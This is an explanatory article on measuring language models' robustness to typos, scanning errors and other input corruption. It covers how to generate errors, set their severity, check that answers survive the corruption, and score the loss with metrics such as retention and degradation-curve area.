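# Robustness of language models to corrupted input: measuring it, reducing the loss with denoising training and retrieval, and reporting the result

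## What corrupted input is and how language models read it

Language models read text that people type or machines extract, and much of it contains mistakes. Corruption, or noise, is an unintended change to the input, such as a typo or a dropped word, that leaves the correct answer unchanged. A model is robust to the extent that such changes do not lower its accuracy. Testing robustness requires measuring accuracy on the original inputs (clean accuracy) and on corrupted versions of the same inputs (noisy accuracy).

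In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) misspelled one word of a simple question about Iceland. Here is the question without errors, with their typo, as a scanner might misread it, and with two words missing.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | What is the primary language in Iceland? |
| Typo | What is the primary lnaguage in Iceland? |
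| Scanning errors | Wbat is the prirnary language in lceland? |
| Words missing | What the primary language Iceland? |

A robust model answers "Icelandic" all four times. The last version still includes the country's name and is still a question about its language, so it contains everything needed to answer. If "Iceland" were missing instead, no answer would be correct, and a good model would ask which country the user meant.

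*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of typo: a wrong key, an extra key, a missed key, and two letters in the wrong order. Scanning errors come from the shapes of letters and the condition of the paper. Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a picture of a page into text, runs words together and confuses similar-looking letters.

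*MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) tests models with error-free questions about historical documents whose scanned text contains errors. In the English documents, about 10% of characters and 26% of words were wrong on average. The responses of Qwen-2.5 72B contained the right answer 60.0% of the time with corrected English text and 54.3% with the raw scanned text. In French the figure fell further, from 57.6% to 46.1%, although the scanned text had only about half as many wrong characters, so the loss evidently depends on more than the error rate.

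### How a language model reads text

Before a language model processes text, a program called a subword tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. The model receives the sequence of tokens rather than the letters. A misspelling usually changes where the cuts fall.

Most current chat systems are autoregressive models, which learn by predicting each token from the tokens before it. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the training goal as making this sum as large as possible over a huge body of text:

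$$\sum_i \log \Pr(x_{i+1} \mid x_0, \dots, x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. The sum grows when the model gives a high probability to the actual next token. When such a model processes a misspelled word, it can interpret the word using only the text to its left. Later positions can use the misspelling itself, but they are also affected by the model's earlier interpretation of it.

Masked-word prediction hides some tokens and trains the model to fill them in. For example, the model has to recover "early" and "worm" from "The ___ bird catches the ___", and it may use the words on both sides of each gap. BERT, a widely used model from 2018, learned mainly this way.

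In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder reads the whole input in both directions, and the decoder then writes the output one token at a time, using what the encoder produced. This design suits translation, where the input and output are different texts. It also suits repairing damaged text. For example, the encoder reads "The puppies are ___ outside ___ house" and the decoder writes the full sentence. Denoising pre-training trains a model to reconstruct the original text from a deliberately damaged copy.

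All of these kinds of pre-training need only raw text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of labeled examples for one task, such as travel reviews marked positive or negative. Large models can often skip fine-tuning because an instruction in the prompt is enough. The two stages need to be considered separately for robustness, because the training data may include corrupted text in only one of them.

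In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds texts relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt when the model is used. A model asked where the 2028 Olympics will take place can then find the answer in a retrieved encyclopedia entry on the Los Angeles Games. The search can also return the wrong text. In another example from Xiao and Zhu, it returns one about the 2024 Games in Paris, and the prompt has to tell the model that it may decline to answer.

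### Corruption, attack and changed meaning

Random corruption is chosen without regard to the model, whereas an attacker searches for the change that most harms a specific model. Suppose a question has 100 possible one-typo versions and a model answers 99 of them correctly. The model scores 99% on that question under random typos, but zero if an attacker finds the remaining version. A company whose customers type carelessly needs to know the accuracy under random typos, while the developers of a spam filter need to know the accuracy under attack, because spammers have a reason to look for the version that fails.

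*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) covers both cases for models that turn a user's utterance into a decision. Typos in 10% of the words, and mixed noise in 10% or 20%, lowered the accuracy of a model called Jev by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points on average. A greedy attack, which adds damaging typos one at a time, needed only a few to overturn confident decisions by another model, Laya. These results show why an average loss cannot be used as a worst-case estimate, although they don't measure the gap between the two because they come from different models.

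Resistance to attacks also does not guarantee resistance to noise. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, tested diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps. Adding strings of four to eight tokens, optimized to harm performance, did not lower the accuracy of the diffusion model LLaDA-8B on trivia questions. Ordinary noise lowered its accuracy on the same kind of question from 18.5% to an average of 12.8% across 32 combinations of noise type and severity (how much of the input is corrupted).

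Changes that alter the correct answer do not count as corruption here. For example, changing one letter of "Iceland" can turn a question about Iceland's language into one about Ireland's. A model that then answers "English" is right, but an evaluator who still expects "Icelandic" will mark it wrong. Inserting "not" has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping typos out of numbers, whether written as digits or words, because changing a quantity in an arithmetic problem changes the solution.

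Moradi and Samwald tested whether altered texts keep their meaning by showing them to 20 people. For changes the researchers expected to be harmless, such as misspellings, repeated words and wrong verb forms, participants judged 94% of the samples understandable and unchanged in meaning. The riskier changes were deleted words, synonyms, negation and changed word order. Of those samples, only 39% still fitted the original label, 12% needed a new one, and 49% were meaningless.

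An evaluation that applies such changes automatically and keeps the old labels will therefore overstate the loss, perhaps by a lot. The same study had annotators correct or remove bad samples for deletion, synonyms and negation, but not for word order, so the large drops it reports for scrambled sentences probably come partly from questions that nobody could have answered.

From here on, robustness means robustness to random corruption that leaves the answer alone.

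### Early findings, 2017 to 2021

Early work on the problem in neural models was in machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017, usually cited as 2018) tested three systems on translating TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Their own character-based system scored 34.8 on clean German. Its score fell to 14.0 with real misspellings in about 40% of the words, to 9.3 with two letters swapped in every word of four letters or more, and to 1.0 with the letters of every word fully shuffled.

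These levels of corruption are far beyond what a careless typist produces, yet people can cope with some of them. The paper opens with the well-known scrambled passage about a study at "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy", and a German speaker who had never seen it translated a German version without trouble. Given the same text, one of the systems produced repeated phrases about Cambridge being one of the most important features of Cambridge.

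Belinkov and Bisk also tried the obvious cure, training on noisy text. It worked for the noise in the training data and hardly at all for anything else. A German system that had trained on keyboard typos scored 33.3 on keyboard typos but 13.9 on natural misspellings, no better than the system that had trained on clean text. Mixing shuffled letters, keyboard typos and natural errors in training brought the score on natural errors up to 31.6. (They call their method "adversarial" training, an older and looser use of the word: nobody had optimized the noise against a model.)

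*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that training on a mixture of artificial errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU score lost to natural errors, with little loss on other text. The same training made no significant difference on MTNT, a separate benchmark of noisy text.

In 2021, Moradi and Samwald fine-tuned four language models, including BERT and the related RoBERTa, on clean data for five tasks and then made a single change to each test item. Swapping two neighboring letters in one word lowered BERT's score on classifying questions by type from 90.4 to 76.5, and RoBERTa's from 93.1 to 76.7. Making more changes to each question added little to the loss. Across all the character-level changes, BERT lost 15.8 points on this task with one change per question and 18.3 with up to four. ELMo, an older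 model that builds its word representations from characters, lost only 8.8, though it started from a lower score.

Those models are now outdated, but newer small and mid-sized models, at least, still have the weakness. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families and found losses in all three. The losses were much larger in mathematical reasoning than in judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Korean misspellings still lower the accuracy of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3.

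It is hard to predict how much accuracy a given model will lose on corrupted input. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on recognizing what a user wants. The model with the best clean accuracy on one dataset, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The comparison used only 500 items and one random draw of the noise, so the exact ratio is unreliable. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between a model's size and its robustness, and a few models scored slightly higher on the altered text than on the original.

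### Two proposed remedies

One claim is that denoising pre-training reduces the loss caused by corrupted input. *BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced an encoder-decoder model that learned by restoring documents with missing passages and shuffled sentences. This might help because the model has had long practice at restoring damaged text, and its encoder can use the words after an error as well as those before it.

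However, BART's pre-training may not make it resistant to typos. The damage in that training consists of gaps and reordering, not misspelled words, and the translation experiments suggest that training on one kind of damage carries over poorly to another. BERT and RoBERTa were also pre-trained to fill gaps, and one typo still lowered their scores by about 14 to 16 points. Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned BART on undamaged input and aimed to improve generation and comprehension, so resistance to typos is an inference from their method.

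The other claim is that retrieval reduces the loss. A typo in a question can hide the word that the model needs to recall a fact. If the search system still finds the right article, the text contains the correct spelling with the answer close by, so the model has to recall less. *RARE* (2025) defines a retrieval system as robust if it still answers correctly, whatever the search returns, when the model can do so without retrieval. When the model can't, the system must use a correct document if it has one and otherwise decline to answer. The weak point is the search, which uses the same corrupted question and may return the wrong article.

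*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) combined retrieval with denoising training. It used a large BART model to write the answers, as the survey *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge* (2023) describes, and its output was more factual than that of BART alone. But retrieval can improve accuracy without reducing the amount lost to corrupted input. Suppose typos lower a model's accuracy from 60% to 50% without retrieval and from 75% to 65% with it. Retrieval has then added 15 points to both clean and noisy accuracy, but typos still lower accuracy by 10 points.

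## Choosing the corruption and setting its severity

To test a model on corrupted input, an evaluator must decide which errors to add, where in the prompt to put them, which words to leave alone and how much of the text to damage. Each choice affects the size of the measured loss.

### Which errors to add

The best guide to which corruption to choose, and how severe to make it, is a sample of real input from the intended use. In *WaLLM* (2025), which describes a WhatsApp chatbot, 9% of free-form queries contained spelling errors and 11% were lists of keywords. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that about 14% of health searches contain typos. Most real queries therefore contain no typos. If 9% of queries contain typos and a model's accuracy on those queries falls by 10 points,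 its overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 points.

Some corruptions barely affect performance. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* reports that lowercasing the text caused no measurable loss among 28 reasonably accurate models, and removing punctuation caused almost none. Swapping neighboring words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average, and typos caused the largest drop. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that inserting fillers such as "um" left accuracy nearly unchanged.

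They also simulated speech-recognition and scanning errors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On 100 problems with 10% of words corrupted, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 95% to 93% with sound-alike words, 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swapped letters. Real scans of the historical documents described earlier lowered accuracy more than the simulated scanning errors did, by 5.7 points in English and 11.5 in French. Simulated character confusions may therefore be too mild, and evaluators with access to real scans should use them.

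Models also differ in which errors lower their accuracy most. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) corrupted six multiple-choice benchmarks. Runs of extra spaces, which text extraction from PDFs can produce, lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 more than typos did, while typos lowered GPT-5's accuracy more. This comparison depends on the severity settings, which were a 50% chance of a typo in each word and a 10% chance of extra spaces after each character.

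### Where to put the errors and what to protect

A prompt can contain instructions, solved examples, a question and answer options, but a user typically types only the question. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes a setup that puts typos only in the problem text and leaves the system prompt and answer-format markers intact. In coding problems, the setup corrupts only the docstring, which explains in words what the program should do.

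When Romanou and colleagues split words in prompts from the coding benchmark HumanEval, models copied the splits into their programs, writing "numbe r" for the variable "number". Nearly all the programs failed, though their logic was often intact.

Zhao and colleagues corrupted the passages, questions, answer options and solved examples (the examples kept their correct answers) but left the instructions clean. This setup suits an application in which users type all of that text. If the application supplies the options or examples, an evaluator should leave them clean.

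Errors in irrelevant text do little damage. Zhu and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to mathematics problems, then swapped letters in either the relevant text or an equally long stretch of irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the errors were in the relevant text and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant text. A 10% typo rate can therefore reduce accuracy much less in a long passage, where most words are irrelevant to the answer, than in a one-line question.

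The corruption should leave numbers unchanged, since changing a quantity changes the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues took GSM8K problems that four models had solved and swapped letters in 10% of the words. The models then answered wrongly in 77% of cases when a swap hit a number and in 33% otherwise. Some of the large mathematics losses in their study therefore come from changed questions rather than failures to cope with typos.

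Protecting every name from corruption would make the test too easy, because people often misspell names and the name may be the word that matters most in a trivia question. A reasonable compromise is to corrupt names but discard any result that spells a different name, as when "Iceland" becomes "Ireland". The same check works for words such as "not" and "less".

### How MulTypo generates typos

MulTypo, the program that Zhao and colleagues wrote, imitates typing on a physical keyboard in 12 languages. It works as follows.

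1. It multiplies the number of words by the chosen typo rate and rounds the result. A 20-word text at 10% gets two typos.
2. It draws a word at random, favoring long ones. The probability of drawing word $w_i$ is proportional to the square root of its length, $|w_i|$:

$$P(w_i) = \frac{\sqrt{|w_i|}}{\sum_j \sqrt{|w_j|}}$$

A nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. The program skips one-letter words and any word that contains a listed number, such as "7" or "three".

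3. It draws a position within the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, because people rarely mistype it. The second has a weight of 0.1, the last has 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between. In "language", the last letter has a 19% chance and the second about 10%.
4. It draws an operation. Replacing, deleting and transposing letters each have a probability of 28.25%, and inserting one has 15.25%. Replacement and insertion use the keys immediately to the left and right. Transposition requires letters that a touch typist types with different hands, so "language" can become "lnaguage" but not "langugae".
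5. It checks that the change is valid and does not, for instance, undo an earlier typo. Then it halves that word's weight and repeats the process until the text has enough typos or the program reaches its retry limit.

To test whether MulTypo's typos look human, the researchers asked at least 15 people per language to judge 30 corrupted sentences, half from MulTypo and half from a simpler program that ignored the keyboard layout. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages, all except Arabic. Sentences with more typos looked less natural in every language.

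These judgments concern physical keyboards. Typing on a phone produces different errors, and autocorrect removes some but introduces wrong words, so MulTypo is less representative of the errors in WhatsApp messages.

MulTypo's errors may also be too mild. The researchers tested one small Gemma model on them and on WikiTypo, a collection of real errors from Wikipedia's edit history. The model scored higher with MulTypo in 13 of 15 comparisons. On mathematics at a 70% typo rate, it scored 38.8 with MulTypo and 16.4 with WikiTypo. Some of the difference probably comes from WikiTypo's word substitutions, which can change the meaning.

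### MulTypo results for 18 models

Zhao and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They tested each model in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which had further training to follow requests. They used typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, and gave each model three solved examples by default.

The effect of typos depended heavily on the task. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the Qwen models lost almost no accuracy at a 10% typo rate, and even the mainly English OLMo models lost less than 10 points at 70%. On Belebele, a reading test with four answer options, Qwen's accuracy fell from just over 50% to about 45% at a 10% typo rate. In school mathematics, it fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at a 70% typo rate, though the researchers cut off answers at 200 tokens, which may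 have lowered both scores. On much harder competition problems, accuracy also generally fell as typos increased, but that test covered only Qwen models and 60 problems per language.

Larger models usually lost a smaller share of their clean score. The table gives this relative drop for instruction-tuned models at a 10% typo rate, averaged over tasks and languages.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
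|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

The pattern holds for Gemma and OLMo but not for Qwen. It also fails in *LANTERN*, where Phi-4 had the largest drop (9.79%) on the MuSR reasoning test, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct improved slightly. Testing a model is therefore a better guide to its robustness than its size.

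Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not reduce the drop caused by typos. The tuned Gemma models' mathematics scores fell from about 48 to 33 at a 40% typo rate, and tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions. Because tuned models started from higher scores, whether they are less robust depends on whether the evaluator measures the drop in points or as a share of the clean score. Adding more solved examples to the prompt, up to five, also did not narrow the gap between clean and noisy scores.

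The drop also depended on the language. At 10%, results in English ranged from a relative drop of 5.6% for Qwen to a slight gain for Gemma. The drop was between 5.9% and 17.5% in Bengali, and between 4.7% and 15.8% in Russian. Testing only in English can therefore miss a serious problem for users of other languages.

### Converting between units of severity

"10% noise" can mean 10% of words or 10% of characters, and the two are far apart. Suppose each character has an independent probability $p$ of being wrong. A word of $L$ letters escapes only if all its letters do, which has probability $(1-p)^L$. The share of such words with at least one error is therefore

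$$1-(1-p)^L$$

| Share of characters corrupted | Five-letter words affected | Eight-letter words affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 8% |
| 5% | 23% | 34% |
| 10% | 41% | 57% |
| 25% | 76% | 90% |

In a text of five-letter words, changing one letter in each of 10% of the words changes only 2% of the characters. Corrupting 10% of characters is therefore a much harsher test than corrupting 10% of words this way.

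The formula fails when errors cluster. Joshi and colleagues set their typo levels at 10%, 30% and 50% of characters, but damaged 20% to 50% of the letters in each word they chose. At the 10% level, the damaged words make up 20% of the text if half their letters are wrong, and 50% of the text if only a fifth are wrong.

The study set its other corruptions as percentages of words: 10%, 20% and 30% for sound-alike words, and 10%, 30% and 50% for deletions. It labels the levels low, medium and high for every type of corruption, so the severity of "medium" depends on the type.

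Even with a clear unit, the realized severity can differ from the nominal one, the rate the evaluator requested. For example, "What is the primary language in Iceland?" has seven words, so a nominal rate of 10% calls for 0.7 typos. MulTypo rounds this up to one, which affects 14% of the words. At 5%, it rounds 0.35 down to zero and leaves the question clean. At high rates, some words get two typos. In a sentence of ten equally long words, for instance, seven typos land on about six different words. Protecting some words from corruption can also make the realized severity differ from the nominal one.

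An evaluator should compare each corrupted text with its original and report the shares of words and characters that changed, along with the nominal corruption rate. Reporting how many items did not change also helps, since they lower the average performance loss.

### How many severity levels to use

Testing at several severity levels gives a degradation curve, which plots performance against severity. The curve shows whether accuracy declines steadily or holds up and then collapses, which a single level can't show. The low end deserves the most attention because real text is only lightly corrupted and because accuracy can fall to the level of guessing at a lower severity than expected.

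Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. It scored 75.8% on clean text and 65.3% when 5% of the words contained a typo from hitting a neighboring key. The score was 58.6% with typos in 10% of the words, 48.2% at 20%, and 50.5% at 30%. Guessing gives 50%, so the small rise between 20% and 30% is not meaningful, and testing only at those two levels would have missed the entire decline.

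A sensible default is to test on clean text and on text with 5%, 10% and 20% of words corrupted, plus one higher level as a stress test. In questions of fewer than ten words, a 5% rate often produces no typos, so it is better to set the number of typos per question (one, two or three) and report the resulting percentages.

### Checking that the answer survives

Protecting certain words reduces the number of spoiled questions, but someone still has to check the corrupted ones. Romanou and colleagues focused on four risky changes: typos, split words, merged words and the deletion of common words such as "of". For each combination of change and benchmark, three annotators compared 35 corrupted questions with the originals and judged whether each still had the same answer. GPT-5 then judged 100 questions per combination.

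GPT-5 rejected five of 2,400 questions, or 0.2%. In typical failures, the corruption broke "greater than" or removed "of" between two quantities. But GPT-5's judgments matched the annotators' only 94% of the time. Because GPT-5 rejected so few questions, most of the disagreements are probably questions that it accepted and people rejected, which would put the failure rate closer to 5%. The annotators also saw the original questions, which makes damaged text easier to understand. A stricter test would give people only the corrupted question and ask them to answer it.

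Deleting content words risks losing far more information than deleting a word like "of". Joshi and colleagues compared typos, sound-alike words and deletions on medical texts and on sentiment in tweets, using models they identify as GPT, Llama and BlueBERT. Their deletions, which they call redactions, removed nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For example, they deleted "icterus" and "life" from a question about a drug's effect on "scleral icterus and overall quality of life".

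They summarized 24 comparisons for each type of corruption:

| Corruption | Score rose | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Deletions did the most harm, but the scoring used the original answers even when the deleted words were needed to work them out. The result is a useful warning that patients who leave out details will get worse answers. It is less useful as a measure of robustness, because no model can recover a symptom missing from its input.

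A higher score after corruption can also indicate a bad label. The same study describes a text about gallbladder cancer that the dataset labels as a digestive disease. The model classified it as a tumor, which is also true, but this answer was scored as wrong. When the researchers corrupted key terms such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to "digestive disease", which was scored as correct.

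### Combining corruptions

Real users can make several kinds of error at once. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, rewrote benchmark questions in the style of beginners with eight different first languages and then added MulTypo typos. To see whether the two losses simply add up, they calculated an interaction:

$$\delta = (\Delta_{\text{non-native}} + \Delta_{\text{typos}}) - \Delta_{\text{both}}$$

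Each $\Delta$ is a drop from the clean score. A positive $\delta$ means the two changes together lower the score by less than the sum of their separate drops, and a negative $\delta$ means they lower it by more.

ChatGPT-5.2 scored 85.7% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. It scored 68.8% with the Arabic-speaker version, 80.8% with typos at a 70% rate, and 64.1% with both. The separate drops are 16.9 and 4.9 points, which add up to 21.8, and the combined drop is 21.6. The interaction is thus 0.2 points, or practically nothing. It stays within 1.5 points of zero for all eight first languages and all three typo rates. (The paper's text gives an average of 10.8 points for this model, which doesn't match the accuracies it reports.)

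LLaMA-3-8B does show a large interaction on MMLU, about 11 points, but this result also needs checking. Typos at 10% lower its score by 10.5 points in standard English and by only about one point in the non-native versions. Any error that raised its clean score of 69.2% would raise the interaction by the same amount.

The pattern varied on other tasks. In school mathematics, the combined loss was roughly the sum of the separate losses. In multi-turn conversation, ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more than that sum, while Qwen2.5-7B lost less. Separate tests therefore can't predict the combined loss, and an evaluator who expects both kinds of error should test them together.

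The 17-point loss from non-native English is surprisingly large compared with the 5-point loss from very heavy typos. Beginner-level rewriting may have removed technical terms that the exam questions needed, so part of the loss may come from missing content.

The order of corruptions also matters. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of corruptions to MMLU questions and found that Qwen3-8B's loss depended on which came first. The order should match how the corruptions happen in practice. For example, a person makes typos before a system strips the punctuation.

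### Results for stronger models

Most detailed studies use small open models. The table collects the typo results for larger commercial systems and DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Model | Typos | Test | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Wrong key in 10% of words | Four tasks, 100 items each | 90.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Wrong key in 10% of words | Four tasks, 100 items each | 90.5% | 75.8% |
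| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% chance per word | Six multiple-choice benchmarks | 78.6% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 50% chance per word | Six multiple-choice benchmarks | 74.0% | 64.7% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | MulTypo, 10% | MMLU | 85.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MulTypo, 10% | MMLU | 83.6% | 81.6% |

The GPT-5.4 figures come from Zhu and colleagues, those for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 from Romanou and colleagues, and the last two from Liu and colleagues. With a nominal 10% of words corrupted, GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points without reasoning and ChatGPT-5.2 lost 0.8. The newer model is unlikely to be ten times as fragile, since the tests used different questions and typo generators, and only MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged.

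The evidence also conflicts on whether reasoning reduces the loss. GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points with reasoning on and 9.3 with it off. Across three kinds of corruption, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.38 points when it reasoned step by step and 2.79 when it didn't. All of these models now have successors, so anyone choosing a current system would need to run a new test.

### Corrupting the training data as well

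All the results in that table come from corrupting only the input at test time. This matches most deployments, where users send messy text to a model that is already trained. The training data probably still contained typos, since text from the web is full of them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why realistic typos do less harm than random ones.

Corrupting the training data as well as the test data instead measures how well a model can learn from noisy text and then work on more of it. The section on BART covers an experiment of this kind, on summarizing US bills from the BillSum dataset. A small loss may mean that the model adapted to that particular noise, as the translation systems described earlier did, and the loss may be larger with other errors. A large loss may mean that the model learned less from damaged examples, even if it could read noisy input well.

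Testing all four combinations of clean and noisy training and test data separates the effect of the training data from the effect of the test input. Suppose a model fine-tuned on clean text scores 80% on clean input and 65% on noisy input, while the same model fine-tuned on noisy text scores 77% and 73%. Noisy training raised the score on noisy input by 8 points and lowered it on clean input by 3. A study that reported only the 80% and the 73% would show a drop of 7 points, which matches neither the first model's 15-point loss nor the second's 4-point loss.

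## Choosing a score for the loss of performance

The same test results can make either of two models look more robust, depending on how an evaluator scores the loss of performance. The table lists five scores. In the formulas, $g$ is the accuracy of random guessing, such as 25% on questions with four options.

| Score | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | clean − noisy | How many more inputs per 100 does the model get wrong? |
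| Relative drop | (clean − noisy) / clean | How large is the loss compared with the clean score? |
| Chance-corrected retention | (noisy − $g$) / (clean − $g$) | How much of its advantage over guessing does the model keep? |
| Area under the degradation curve | Drops at several severities, added up | How large is the loss over a whole range of severities? |
| Flip rate | Changed answers / all items | How often does corruption change the answer, for better or worse? |

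### A worked example

Suppose two models take a test with four options per question. Typos lower model A's accuracy from 90% to 70% and model B's from 50% to 40%.

| Score | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 10 points | B |
| Relative drop | 22% | 20% | B, narrowly |
| Chance-corrected retention | 69% | 60% | A |

Guessing would give 25%, so A's advantage over guessing fell from 65 points to 45, and B's fell from 25 to 15. Suppose that each model can answer a share $k$ of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then $k + (1-k)/4$. By this formula, $k$ was 87% for A on clean text and 60% on noisy text, while for B it was 33% and then 20%. The noise therefore reduced $k$ by two fifths for B and by less than a third for A.

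Noisy accuracy is the score to compare when choosing between these models, and A's is much higher, at 70% against 40%. The drop is useful for other decisions, such as whether to install a spelling corrector, because the absolute drop is roughly the most that a perfect corrector could add to a model's accuracy.

The relative drop is useful for comparing tests of different difficulty. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten models as agents after removing, adding or falsifying information, which goes beyond corruption as defined here. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on professional tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on harder tool-use tasks. The drop was larger in points on the professional tasks (15.3 against 6.6), but larger as a share of the clean score on the tool-use tasks (26.4% against 21.8%). *AgentPerturb* uses the relative drop so that weak models don't look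 robust just because their clean scores were low.

The relative drop can make a serious loss look small when accuracy is close to 100%. A fall in accuracy from 98% to 96% is a relative drop of only 2%, but it doubles the number of errors.

### Correcting for guessing

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, introduced H-Net, a language model that reads bytes and learns how to group them. They tested it on HellaSwag, where a model picks the best of four continuations of a passage. An appendix defines their robustness score:

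$$\text{robustness score} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{perturbed accuracy} - 0.25}{\max(\text{unperturbed accuracy} - 0.25,\ 0)}$$

This is chance-corrected retention with $g$ set to 25%, so model A would score 69 and model B 60. (The section on tokenization gives H-Net's own results.)

The "max" seems to be in the wrong place. As printed, it causes a division by zero whenever clean accuracy is 25% or less, and it still allows a negative score when noisy accuracy is below 25%. The researchers probably meant to put it in the numerator, where it would turn negative scores into zero. It is better to leave it out, because a model that has lost all its ability will have an accuracy slightly above 25% on some noise draws and slightly below on others, and replacing only the negative scores with zero would make its average score too high.

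*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) uses the same formula for any number of options $k$, with $g = 1/k$. With 60 options, $g$ is 1.7%, so the correction makes little difference. For open questions that a model can't guess, $g$ is zero and retention is 100% minus the relative drop.

A baseline of $1/k$ can be too low when some answers are more common than others. If 70% of the reviews in a test are positive, a model that always answers "positive" scores 70%, so 70% is a better baseline than 50%.

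Retention is also unreliable when clean accuracy is close to chance. If a model scores 30% on clean four-option questions, its retention is 60% when its noisy accuracy is 28%, and 120% when it is 31%. On a test of 100 questions, these two results differ by only three correct answers.

Corruption can also push a model toward one answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all nouns from MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of the clean items and 87% of the damaged ones. By raw accuracy, it retained only 22% of its performance above chance. Removing nouns often makes a question unanswerable, so this doesn't measure robustness in the sense used here, but typos could cause the same scoring problem.

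The researchers then corrected for this bias. For each of the three possible answers, they averaged the model's score over all items and subtracted that average before picking the highest-scoring answer. Retention rose to 49%, so the model had still extracted useful information from many items that it got wrong.

Raw accuracy is the right measure of a system as its users will experience it, since they receive the biased answers. Corrected accuracy shows how much of the loss a simple adjustment might recover. Calculating it requires the model's scores for every option, which some commercial services don't provide.

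### Summarizing a degradation curve in one number

Yadav and colleagues calculate the relative drop at each noise rate $r$ and add up the results, multiplying each by the width $\Delta r$ of its step:

$$\text{area} \approx \sum_r \frac{\text{clean} - \text{noisy}_r}{\text{clean}} \cdot \Delta r$$

A smaller area means a smaller loss overall, but two very different curves can have the same area. Here are the relative drops of two invented models, with severity measured as the share of characters corrupted.

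| Model | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| D | 0% | 5% | 15% | 40% |

If each step runs from the previous severity level to the current one, the widths are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10. For model C, the sum is

$$0.10 \cdot 0.05 + 0.15 \cdot 0.05 + 0.20 \cdot 0.10 + 0.25 \cdot 0.10 = 0.0575$$

Model D's sum is also 0.0575. Yet D is clearly the better choice for lightly corrupted text, and C for heavily corrupted text.

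The result also depends on how the evaluator calculates the area. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from no loss at zero severity, gives 0.049 for C and 0.039 for D, so D now looks more robust. A curve measured up to 30% severity also covers more area than one measured up to 10%. An evaluator who reports an area therefore needs to give the severity levels and the method.

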